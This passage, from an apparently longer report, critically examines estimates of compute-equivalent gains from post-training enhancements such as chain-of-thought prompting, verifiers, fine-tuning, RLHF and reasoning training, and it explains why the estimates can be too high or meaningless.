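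The highest result came from a symbolic task in which the model joins the last letters of the words in a name. Written-out reasoning improved the 8-billion-parameter model by more than the gap between it and the 540-billion-parameter model, so the gain was above 67. On a version that differed from the examples in the prompt, the bound fell to 9. The figure of 9 for word problems is more useful, because joining letters has little practical use. Even that figure may be too high, since a second estimate in the survey's appendix, using different models and mostly different tests, was far lower.

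### Verifiers and AlphaCode

The experiment in which OpenAI used a second model, called a verifier, to rate 100 solutions to each problem also used GSM8K. Its gain of more than 26 was harder to achieve than most in the survey because the baseline was a larger model fine-tuned on the verifier's training problems, rather than a plain model. This lower bound applies to training on the full set of 7,500 problems, the largest that OpenAI tried. A later method, which trained verifiers on each step of a solution, had a gain of about 8 over an even stronger baseline, ordinary verifiers.

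AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, writes a thousand or more candidate programs for each problem and discards those that fail the examples in the problem statement. It then submits ten of the rest, and solves the problem if any of the ten is correct. DeepMind added six techniques one after another to a model with about a billion parameters:

| Techniques in use | Problems solved |
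|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| + An extra training task (filling in hidden words) | 6.6% |
| + Tempering | 7.7% |
| + Tags and ratings | 6.8% |
| + Value conditioning | 10.6% |
| + GOLD | 12.4% |
| + Clustering | 12.2% |

A 300-million-parameter model with all six solved 7.5%, slightly more than the larger model solved with none. The larger model had used about 6.5 times as much training compute. (Davidson and colleagues write 5 times in one sentence and give a gain of more than 6 in the next; their own calculation supports the 6.)

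The paper's summary table describes all six as ways of choosing which programs to submit, but only clustering fits that description. Clustering groups programs that behave alike and submits one from each of the ten largest groups, and with a thousand samples it didn't help. Nearly all of the improvement came from two changes to fine-tuning. Value conditioning labels the training solutions as correct or incorrect, so that a user can later request a correct one. GOLD makes the model concentrate on solutions to which it already assigns high probability. The gain of 6 therefore comes mostly from fine-tuning. Choosing among samples can achieve more than this when there are far more samples.

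### Fine-tuning on better data

Minerva, the version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific text with the formulas left intact, required the most one-time compute of any enhancement in the survey. Google ran 1,024 chips for 29 days to train it, about a tenth of the chip time it used to train PaLM.

The two harder tests were MATH, which contains competition problems, and OCWCourses, which contains problems from university science courses. On both, Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat PaLM with 540 billion, a gain of more than 67. On GSM8K and on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, even the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored slightly below the largest PaLM. The gain on these tests must be less than 9, the ratio of the two models' training compute, and the estimate from a fitted line is about 5. The gain from the same fine-tuning was more than ten times as large on MATH and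 OCWCourses as on the other two tests, although all four are tests of mathematics and science.

The survey gives inconsistent figures for the combined gain when Minerva also takes a majority vote over many solutions. Davidson and colleagues put it at 30 on the easier pair of tests in their discussion, but their detailed table has 6 for GSM8K and 12 for the MMLU questions, and the summary table has "more than 6". The detailed table's figures are the ones to use because they come with a description of the calculation, while nothing in the paper supports the 30. By those figures, the vote raised the gain on GSM8K only from 5 to 6, for at least 16 times the inference compute. On the harder tests, the fitted line gives combined gains in the thousands and above, some of which Davidson and colleagues find implausible.

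Orca used another source of data, about 6 million answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its gain of about 10 is based on two broad collections of tests, AGIEval and BIG-Bench Hard. The fine-tuning took 2.5% of the compute used for pre-training, not counting the compute needed to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and generate their answers. The method can't improve the most capable model, since it requires a better one to learn from. But it lets smaller models catch up with little additional compute, which matters for a rule based on training compute.

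A model can learn programming without a teacher because a computer can check its answers. In one experiment, a model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter ran the solutions, and the model trained on those that worked. Training on a million such puzzles improved a 125-million-parameter model more than switching to a 2.7-billion-parameter model did, which gives a compute-equivalent gain of more than 22. The baseline was weak because the plain models had no fine-tuning for programming, and each model had 100 attempts at every puzzle.

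Another test in the same study isolated the effect of checking solutions. Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's unchecked solutions raised its score from 7.5% to 21.5%. When the interpreter first removed the solutions that didn't work, the score reached 38.2%, more than doubling the improvement.

### InstructGPT and the figure of 3,900

The survey's largest estimate is for InstructGPT, the model that introduced the training methods OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 examples of people following instructions. It then asked people to compare the model's answers, trained a reward model on their choices, and used reinforcement learning to train the model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. This second stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Together, the two stages took about 0.3% of the compute used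 for pre-training.

OpenAI measured success by how often raters preferred one model's answers to another's. On that measure, fine-tuning on the examples improved a well-prompted GPT-3 more than a 30-fold increase in size did. RLHF then improved the fine-tuned model more than a 130-fold increase in size did. Davidson and colleagues multiply 30 by 130 to get 3,900. In a footnote to the same passage, they multiply 4 by 130 to get 520, but don't explain the 4.

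Multiplying the gains is risky here because it assumes that the gain from the examples would stay the same at sizes nobody tested. OpenAI's smallest model had 1.3 billion parameters, so a gain of 3,900 implies that it matched a plain model with about 5 trillion, but OpenAI's largest model had only 175 billion. Davidson and colleagues warn elsewhere that the gain from a combination may be much lower than the product of the individual gains. They also call raters' approval an overly optimistic measure, because the reinforcement learning was designed to increase it.

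On most ordinary language tests, InstructGPT did little or no better than GPT-3. The exceptions were TruthfulQA and two summarisation tests, CNN/DM and TLDR, where the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The figure of 130 comes from a direct comparison between two existing models and is much easier to defend than 3,900. Fine-tuning mainly changed how readily the model followed users' requests. Extra pre-training does little to teach this, so the equivalent in training compute is enormous even though the model's knowledge hardly changed.

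### How the results became "5x to 30x"

In the abstract, Davidson and colleagues write that most of the techniques improve performance by more than a 5x increase in training compute would, and some by more than a 20x increase would. The executive summary has "many" instead of "some". "Many" fits the results better, because on the best benchmark for each of the fourteen entries in the table at the start of this section, all the gains exceed 5 and nine exceed 20. Both sentences omit that four of those techniques had a gain of about 2 or less on at least one other test.

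A short account of the paper by Davidson and colleagues on Epoch AI's website gives two more ranges. Its subtitle refers to gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more compute "at less than 1% the cost". In the paper, 5 and 20 are both lower bounds, and many of the techniques exceeded 20, but the subtitle presents 20 as the maximum. The 1% covers only fine-tuning, and Minerva and Orca took more than that. The subtitle also omits that a verifier makes each answer take 200 times as much compute.

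Further down, the same page puts the gain "typically between 5x and 30x for relevant benchmarks". Nine of the fourteen best results fall in that range. The other five are higher, and leaving them out is reasonable because they include the least reliable figures in the survey. The word "relevant" matters more, because it restricts the range to tests of the kind of task a technique is meant to improve.

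The origin of the 30 is unclear. The paper uses it only as the doubtful figure for Minerva and as one of the two factors behind InstructGPT's 3,900, never as the top of a range. The web page has no date, so its wording may be as old as the paper or a later addition. The earliest known use with a firm date is in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a book-length forecast by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, dates its release to 4 June 2024.

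Aschenbrenner credits Epoch AI's survey with finding "effective compute gains of 5-30x on many benchmarks". This wording omits the restriction to relevant benchmarks, and "effective compute" suggests an all-round improvement like that from a larger training run. The chapter does concede that it is hard to measure such gains on the same scale as compute and better training algorithms.

Other summaries of the paper give still different figures. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* puts the improvement at 10x to 100x, which matches a remark in the paper's section on limitations. Epoch AI has thus published ranges that end at 20x, 30x and 100x for the same results. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments, gives a lower figure. It describes a review of 16 methods that improved capabilities about as much as 5 times more training resources would. Two of the 16 had no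 estimate, and most of the rest exceeded 5x on their best tests. A policymaker who relied on the report's description would mistake the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the typical effect.

On tests suited to them, most of the techniques improved the models of the time as much as using at least 5 times the training compute would have, and often more than 20 times. These ranges are not averages, and they don't measure how much better a model becomes overall.

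### How well the figures have aged

The models in the survey are out of date. The strongest was GPT-4, and most of the estimates come from GPT-3, PaLM and smaller models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score on its capability index in September 2026. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cautions that nearly all of the techniques in the survey date from 2022 and 2023, so there is little history for projecting a trend. That is a slight overstatement, since few-shot prompting dates from 2020 and WebGPT, RETRO and the first verifiers from 2021, but four years is still a short record.

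A bigger difficulty is that current models already have several of the 2023 techniques built in. Davidson and colleagues compared many of the techniques with models that had gone through little training beyond pre-training, although instruction training of the kind OpenAI used for InstructGPT was already standard when they wrote. Since then, developers have also trained models to reason at length before they answer, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (October 2025 update) attributes major advances in mathematics, programming and scientific work to this training. Multiplying a current model's training compute by another 5 to 30 to allow for prompting and fine-tuning would therefore count some of the same gains twice.

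*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples let a model match the reasoning performance of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The paper argues that the ability was already present in the pre-trained weights and the examples only brought it out. It concludes that reinforcement learning, prompting and learning from stronger models can never go beyond what pre-training provides. Some older results fit this view. Few-shot examples did little for small GPT-3 models, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools.

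But success with 1,000 examples shows only that that particular model needed little further training to display this ability. It doesn't show whether much longer training would add abilities that pre-training had not supplied. The argument also doesn't apply to browsers and databases, which can supply information that wasn't in the model's training data.

In *forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, Eli and Joel extended the survey's data for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced models, to estimate how quickly the gains were growing. Their estimates were very rough, and they concluded that the existing data was insufficient and that experiments were needed. They also recommended testing dangerous abilities directly, without first converting the results into training compute.

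## Why an estimate can be too high or have no meaning

A large compute-equivalent gain can mean either that the technique raised the score a lot or that more pre-training would have raised it only a little, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

### Large gains on flat baselines

Suppose a technique adds 20 percentage points to a test score. On a straight-line baseline, its gain depends on how many points ten times more training compute would add:

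| Points added by tenfold compute | CEG of a 20-point improvement |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 10,000 |

The technique adds 20 points in every row. The last compute-equivalent gain is a thousand times the first only because scaling up training compute did little to raise scores on that test.

A flatter baseline also makes the gain more sensitive to errors in the estimated slope. Suppose an improvement adds 20 points, and the true slope may be a fifth higher or lower than the estimate. If the estimate is 20 points per tenfold increase in training compute, the gain is between about 7 and 18. If the estimate is 5 points, the gain is between about 2,000 and 100,000.

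An estimate of compute-equivalent gain can depend heavily on the slope, as in one example that Davidson and colleagues left out of their summary table. The agent LATS scored 71 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, while an earlier agent, ReAct, scored 32. With ordinary prompting, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, and Davidson and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train. With a slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, the gain from replacing ReAct with LATS is 10^(39/15), or about 400. A slope of 20 points would make it about 90, and a slope of 10 points about 8,000. The 15 points come from just two models, whose training compute is a guess, and from a different way of prompting than either agent used. Davidson and colleagues call the result very uncertain.

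Minerva has the most extreme estimates. Direct comparison with PaLM showed only that its gain on MATH exceeds 67. Fitting a straight line to PaLM's scores gives a gain of 1,700, or 1,200,000 when Minerva also uses majority voting. These estimates rely largely on extrapolation, because the largest PaLM model used only 67 times as much training compute as the smallest. Even if the 1,200,000 applies to the smallest Minerva, a plain PaLM would need about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to match it, which is 18,000 times what the largest PaLM used and about 90 times the largest known training run.

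The line also greatly exaggerates the effect of the vote. A gain of 1,700 corresponds to 3.2 tenfold increases in compute, and a gain of 1,200,000 to 6.1. For a model of a given size, the vote therefore less than doubled the improvement in percentage points, but it multiplied the gain by 700. Davidson and colleagues suspect that a straight line doesn't describe PaLM's scores well enough. The lower bound of 67 is the one to use because it is the only one of these figures that doesn't depend on the line.

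### Ceilings, plateaus and falling curves

Benchmark scores level off at 100% or earlier, so a straight line fits them only over a limited range. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses results from about 7,000 models on six benchmarks to estimate the scores that the best models reach after post-training with a given amount of pre-training compute. S-shaped curves with a separate floor and ceiling for each benchmark predicted the scores of later models slightly better than more flexible curves did. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the S-shaped curves give an attainable score of 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but only 54% on the hardest problems in MATH.

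The gain is undefined if an enhanced model scores above the ceiling for plain models, and it becomes unreliable well before that point. Suppose a plain model scores 30% and compute raises scores along an S-shaped curve with the slope that Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro. The table shows the gain if plain models can eventually reach 100%, and if they level off at 60%:

| Enhanced score | CEG with a ceiling of 100% | CEG with a ceiling of 60% |
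|---|---|---|
| 45% | 7 | 25 |
| 55% | 21 | 1,100 |
| 59% | 34 | 145,000 |

Someone who doesn't know the ceiling can't tell whether the model in the last row has a gain of 34 or 145,000. Finding the ceiling requires plain models that score close to it, and few studies of enhancements include any.

Whether the estimated gain is too high or too low depends on which part of the S-curve the data covers. On a very hard test, small models all score close to the floor, so a line through their scores is nearly flat. Larger models would soon reach the steep part of the curve, so the line overstates the compute they would need and makes the gain too high. A line fitted to the steep part keeps rising where the real curve flattens, which understates the compute needed and makes the gain too low.

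Zhang and colleagues found that raw pre-trained models quite often scored lower than models trained with less compute, whereas the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently. A CEG normally uses the raw models' curve of score against compute, which is less regular. Where that curve dips, one score corresponds to two or more amounts of compute, so C′ has no single value.

Irregular baselines are common. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined published attempts to predict task scores from pre-training loss and found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, lists tests on which scores jump suddenly, fall as models grow, or fall and then recover. Average scores are steadier,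 and *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) gives a law that predicts them from loss, but leaves predicting individual tasks to future work. A gain measured on a broad average of tests therefore has a more reliable baseline than one measured on a single test, although the average will hide much of a specialised technique's effect.

Some tasks have no baseline to compare against. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), for example, no model with up to 14 billion parameters could solve a multi-step problem without writing out the steps.

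### Undertrained models and mixed families

The definition of the gain assumes compute-optimal models, but in eight of the fourteen entries in the 2023 survey, the larger model was the largest GPT-3 or the largest PaLM. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and PaLM on 1.4, while the rule of thumb for compute-optimal training is about 20. Like Gopher, both probably scored well below what was possible with their training compute. That would make the baseline curve of score against compute too flat, so the estimated gain would be too high.

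Small models from the same families can cause the opposite error. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM was trained on almost 100 tokens per parameter, so a larger model trained on less text could have matched it with less compute. Treating all of its compute as necessary makes the gain too low. The two errors partly cancel when the smallest and largest PaLM are compared directly, but not in the comparison behind the gain of 9 for chain-of-thought prompting. The smaller model in that comparison had 62 billion parameters and was trained on about 13 tokens per parameter, close to the rule of thumb, so nearly all of the error makes the gain too high.

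Using models from different families can make an estimate too high or too low. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in compute efficiency even among one developer's models, which is larger than most of the gains in the survey. Two models from different developers could therefore differ in compute efficiency by a factor of 20 for reasons unrelated to the technique.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* offers a partial remedy. It converts its combined measure of a model's ability into the compute that a model from a chosen reference family, Meta's Llama 2, would have needed to match it. This puts models from many families on one compute scale. Davidson and colleagues mention that scaling laws could correct for differences in design, but they did not make this correction for Toolformer or Orca.

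### Favourable tests, weak baselines and the highest pair

Researchers who invent a technique usually also choose the tests for it, and Davidson and colleagues expect this to raise the estimates. They also note that nobody can calculate a CEG unless the paper reports results for larger plain models, which researchers are more likely to include if the comparison flatters their technique. The survey may therefore have drawn disproportionately on tests where scaling did badly.

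Eli and Joel tried to allow for this by estimating each technique's gain on an average task. They reduced the gain for verifiers from 26 to 20, the gain for AlphaCode's techniques from 6 to 3, and the gain for training on self-written puzzles from 22 to 5. They describe these adjustments as ad hoc, so the new figures are guesses.

Weak baselines also raise the estimates. Zhang and colleagues found that raw pre-trained models were already close to the best post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below them on hard mathematics and on following instructions. Almost any fine-tuning will look powerful on an instruction test if the baseline has had no fine-tuning, but the same technique might add little to a model that has already had ordinary instruction training. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the self-written puzzles.

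Their rule of keeping the highest result from all the pairs on a benchmark pushes the estimate up further when the results are rough estimates rather than certain lower bounds. Suppose the true gain is 5 and five pairs each give a rough estimate of it, with independent errors that are typically a factor of two in either direction. The highest of the five estimates will typically be about 11.

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, can raise or lower an estimate. If the questions are in the fine-tuning data, the enhanced model scores too high, which makes the estimated gain too high. If they are in the pre-training data and larger models memorise more of them, baseline scores rise too steeply with training compute, which makes the estimated gain too low. Training on problems that resemble the test questions has similar effects and is harder to detect.

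Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. They compared models released before and after the questions became public, using scores on an older test, MATH-500, to predict each model's AIME score. Among 90 models, the later ones did slightly better than predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The comparison could have missed modest contamination, and any leak of MATH-500 could have affected both groups.

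### A second estimate for chain-of-thought prompting

Davidson and colleagues checked their PaLM-based estimates for chain-of-thought prompting against data from another paper. Because the largest PaLM was undertrained, they repeated the calculation with models from the AI company Anthropic.

The data came from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which studied whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. Lanham and colleagues gave models of several sizes eight multiple-choice tests, with and without written reasoning. Davidson and colleagues read the scores of the 52-billion- and 175-billion-parameter models from a graph and drew a straight line between the two scores without reasoning. They used the line to find the size at which a model without reasoning would match the 52-billion-parameter model with reasoning.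 The table shows the results next to the scores Lanham and colleagues reported for the largest model.

| Test | CEG at 52 billion parameters | Largest model without reasoning | Largest model with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing texts) | 2 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.7 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1.5 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 1.4 | 96% | 96% |
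| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1.4 | 59% | 63% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 1.3 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.2 | 68% | 71% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.05 | 28% | 43% |

Seven of the eight gains lie between 1.2 and 2, with a geometric mean of about 1.5. The eighth is meaningless, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. Without written reasoning, the 175-billion-parameter model did worse on AQuA than the 52-billion-parameter one, so the line slopes downwards. The higher score with written reasoning therefore corresponds to a smaller model on that line, with about 2.6 billion parameters, and the improvement appears as a loss. Written reasoning helped the largest model most on AQuA, raising its score by 15 points.

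The HellaSwag gain is also suspect because it is the highest in the table, even though written reasoning lowered the largest model's score by almost 5 points. On ARC Easy, a model that already scores 96% has almost no room to improve.

Davidson and colleagues give two reasons for the lower figures. Most of the new tests involve less mathematics or symbol manipulation, and the models were probably less undertrained than PaLM. A third likely reason is that Anthropic had already trained the models to be helpful assistants, which made them a stronger baseline than plain PaLM.

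The check also has weaknesses. It uses only two model sizes, although the survey's method requires at least three. It also assumes that both models saw the same number of tokens, which Lanham and colleagues don't state. If both models did, the larger one had less than a third as many tokens per parameter as the smaller one, so at most one of them could have been close to compute-optimal.

The only mathematical test among the eight gave no usable result, so the gain of 9 on word problems could still be right. But the new figures show that it is a poor guide to the gain on science questions or general knowledge. Eli and Joel settled on about 3 for an average task, a compromise between 9 and 1.5.

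### Averaging many rough estimates

Davidson and colleagues accept that individual estimates are noisy but argue that many of them together can still be informative. They conclude that enhancements can cheaply provide improvements that would otherwise take 10 to 100 times as much pre-training. They add that experiments could identify the most misleading estimates, which researchers could then correct or leave out.

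Whether the argument works depends on the kind of error. On a logarithmic scale, each estimate is the sum of three parts:

log(estimate) = log(true gain) + shared bias + random error

Averaging reduces only the random error. If fourteen independent estimates are each typically wrong by a factor of 3, their geometric mean is typically off by a factor of only about 1.3. But if all fourteen are also too high by a factor of 3, the mean will be too, and a hundred more estimates of the same kind wouldn't help. A typical gain estimated at 20 would then really be about 7, less than one order of magnitude.

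Several errors are shared across the survey's estimates and mostly push them up. Many comparisons depend on the same undertrained GPT-3 and PaLM models, nearly all the tests were chosen by people with a technique to promote, and the same rule selected the highest pair throughout. The main effect in the other direction is that many of the figures are lower bounds, so the true gain on those tests could be much higher. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger. Repeating the calculation for chain-of-thought prompting lowered the figure by a factor of about six, though on different tests.

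The kind of average also matters. InstructGPT's 3,900 alone would add almost 280 to an ordinary mean of fourteen figures. A median or geometric mean is less affected by one very large figure, but an average of lower bounds is still only a lower bound.

The estimates together are enough to conclude that gains of several times are common on suitable tests, but not whether the typical gain is closer to 5 or 30. If the techniques had barely helped on those tests, it is very unlikely that so many small enhanced models would have beaten much larger plain ones.

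### A controlled experiment

Davidson and colleagues suggest a better method for future work. Researchers would train one family of models compute-optimally, choose the benchmarks in advance, and test every model with and without the enhancement. They could then fit a curve to each set of results and report the gain at each model size.

The errors above suggest further requirements. The plain models should get well-chosen prompts and ordinary instruction training, unless that training is the enhancement being tested. Models of every size should be trained on the same data because, as *Small-Scale Experiments* reports, pre-training loss corresponds reliably to ability only when the pre-training data stays fixed. Repeated runs would show how much of a difference is due to chance, and publishing every result would prevent anyone from reporting only the best.

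The plain family should also include models trained with enough compute to match the enhanced ones, so that nobody has to extrapolate. This is the expensive part, because confirming a gain of 30 for a model trained with 10²² FLOP requires training a plain model with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as GPT-3 took.

Testing existing models takes much less compute than training new ones. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* fitted separate curves to 77 pre-trained models' GSM8K scores with ordinary prompting, chain-of-thought prompting, and a majority vote over five chains of thought. Curves fitted to the 47 models with the least training compute predicted the scores of the other 30 well. Since the horizontal axis is in Llama 2-equivalent compute, the horizontal distance between two curves is a CEG relative to Llama 2. This method avoids relying on a single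 pair of models, but the models still differ in their data and training, and the paper infers the compute scale from scores on other benchmarks.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, came closer to a controlled test by using chess. They trained language models of the same design, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the moves in human games. They varied pre-training compute a thousandfold and tried several model sizes at each budget to find the best mix of size and data. They then fine-tuned models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and used reinforcement learning to improve them on chess puzzles. The study covered 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning. No board position appeared in more than one of the pre-training, puzzle-training and test sets, which rules out the simplest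 form of contamination.

Reinforcement learning substantially raised the share of puzzles that the models solved in a single attempt. When each model had 16 attempts per puzzle, however, the larger models' scores hardly changed and sometimes fell slightly. The same training would therefore have a gain well above 1 when measured with one attempt and around 1 or lower with 16. Experimenters have to decide in advance how many attempts to allow.

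Shen and colleagues mainly used their data to work out how to divide a compute budget. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. They also found that pre-training loss predicted the score after reinforcement learning, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.99. This is encouraging for the CEG because it suggests enhanced models can also follow a regular curve, at least when one team controls the whole process.

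The largest pre-training budget in the chess experiments was about 5,000 times smaller than GPT-3's, and chess puzzles have a single correct move at each step, which makes success unusually easy to check. A smaller test on mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model, showed a similar pattern. Only the amount of training text varied in that test, so it can't replace a baseline of compute-optimal models.

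## The tenfold estimate for reasoning models

The 2023 survey predates the most important post-training enhancement so far, training a model to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI released a preview of the first such model, o1, in September 2024. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated that this training, together with the longer answers it makes useful, improved results on mathematics and science tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would.

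Reasoning training starts from an existing language model. Developers usually fine-tune it on written-out solutions, then give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks. The model writes a chain of thought for each problem, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make chains like the successful ones more likely. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, calls this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and lists it as a basic method of post-training, along with supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences.

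Chain-of-thought prompting also makes a model write out its steps, but it doesn't require training the model to reason well. Such training, done through reinforcement learning, raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps, according to an essay that Epoch AI wrote with policy writers from Google DeepMind.

### How a score becomes a gain of nine

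The same essay compares GPT-4o with o1-high, the version of o1 that thinks longest. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. On level 5 problems, the hardest in MATH, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1-high scored 95%.

To convert differences like these into compute, Ho and Berg collected the training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models and fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. In its simplest form, such a curve is

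log-odds of the score = a + b × log₁₀(C)

where C is pre-training compute, and a and b are constants that the fit determines. Solving for C at the reasoning model's score s gives C′:

log₁₀(C′) = (log-odds of s − a) / b

Dividing C′ by GPT-4o's training compute gave a gain of about 9 on GPQA Diamond.

The estimated gain depends heavily on the slope b. Going from 48% to 77% raises the log-odds by about 1.29. If GPT-4o lies on the curve, a gain of 9 implies a slope of about 1.35 for each tenfold increase in compute. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of only 0.79 on MMLU-Pro, which would put the gain from the same improvement at about 43. The tests differ, so 43 is not an alternative estimate for GPQA Diamond, but a fit to a handful of GPT models can't determine the slope precisely.

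GPT-4o may also lie off the curve. If it scored higher than the curve predicts for its compute, it would have a gain above 1 before any reasoning training, and the method would include that gain in its estimate for o1. If it scored lower, the estimate for o1 would be too small.

Ho and Berg repeated the calculation with other OpenAI reasoning models, and on MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME competition. They also compared the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Users can turn on "extended thinking" in the newer model and limit its length, so the comparison covers the newer model with and without it. The Claude gains were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate around 10, and Ho and Berg describe the OpenAI results as broadly similar.

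They consider the tenfold gain plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, at least on these tests. The comparison is uncertain because a tenfold gain falls within the range that Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM.

A month later, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) used the estimate to calculate compute savings. In its illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training would achieve the same performance after only $20 million of pre-training. Ho and Berg had instead calculated how much compute it would take to match the gains from reasoning training without using it. Using one figure for both calculations assumes that reasoning training multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every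 scale, which a few model pairs can't establish.

### Guessed pairs and a moving baseline

The calculation uses a reasoning model and the model it was built from, but OpenAI and Anthropic had not identified the earlier models. Ho and Berg assumed that o1 was built from GPT-4o. They also assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet shared a base with its predecessor, because Anthropic had described it as an "upgraded version" of that model. They considered o3 the most speculative case, since OpenAI could have built it on GPT-4.1.

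Evidence from late 2026 supports most of these guesses. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pre-training loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning, so two models built on the same base should have the same loss. A Chinese press report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the losses the two companies released. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of 0.904, and o3 has 0.902. On Anthropic's separate scale, both Claude models have 0.279. The research firm SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series.

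Equal losses don't prove that the models share a base, though such close agreement would otherwise be a notable coincidence. Even if they do, reasoning training may not be the only thing that changed. Anthropic also had four months between the two Claude releases to improve its ordinary fine-tuning, and the estimate for reasoning would include any resulting gains.

The data come from only two companies. Ho and Berg had too few points to fit a curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok, they had no compute estimates for Gemini, and the Llama family had no clear reasoning model. DeepSeek's models would have been awkward to compare in any case, because DeepSeek trained V3, the non-reasoning base of its reasoning model R1, partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1.

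The gain was larger on Mock AIME than on MATH for the OpenAI models, but larger on MATH for the Claude models. Ho and Berg also could not rule out contamination.

The estimate also leaves out progress in pre-training methods, which probably makes it too low. Newer GPT models score higher partly because OpenAI trained them with better methods, but if scores are plotted against compute alone, the whole improvement looks like an effect of compute. This makes the curve too steep, so it underestimates how much extra compute a plain model would need to match o1.

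This problem would be worse with current models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's published losses fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz (2026) infers from the same data in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Most of the difference between two releases from that period plausibly came from what happened after pre-training. Repeating the exercise with two OpenAI models from 2026 would require separating the effect of reasoning training from that of rapid improvement in the base model.

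Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain, but fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks, which seems right. The jump from 50% to 95% on MATH level 5 doesn't depend on any curve, and the pairs now look sound. The tenfold estimate is much less certain than the conclusion that the gain was large.

### Where reasoning helps

Most techniques in the 2023 survey helped with a narrow set of tasks, but reasoning training seems to help with a wider range. Ho and Berg compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on each test in Epoch AI's collection. They found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the tests. On most of the others, reasoning models scored more than 5 percentage points higher.

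However, a five-point gain is equivalent to far less than a tenfold increase in compute. On the slope that Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, going from 50% to 55% takes less than twice the compute. The estimate of 10 comes from three tests of mathematics and science, where reasoning helps most, and the broader comparison doesn't show that it holds for nine-tenths of what models do.

Two of the tests with hardly any improvement were a creative writing benchmark and GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken. Stories are hard to mark automatically, so they are hard to use in reinforcement learning. The GeoBench result is more puzzling, because SemiAnalysis says o3 had become able to identify a picture's location by zooming in on the image. The results may differ depending on whether the model had such tools during the test. Ho and Berg also found exceptions in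 the other direction. On AidanBench, which tests open-ended creative answers, o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a model known for good writing and probably trained with more compute.

The benchmarks favour reasoning models because most of the tests have short answers that a program can check, and developers train these models on that kind of task. Epoch AI later found that AI progress had accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared, but warned that the speed-up may not extend to tasks where correctness is hard to verify.

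### Better training or longer answers

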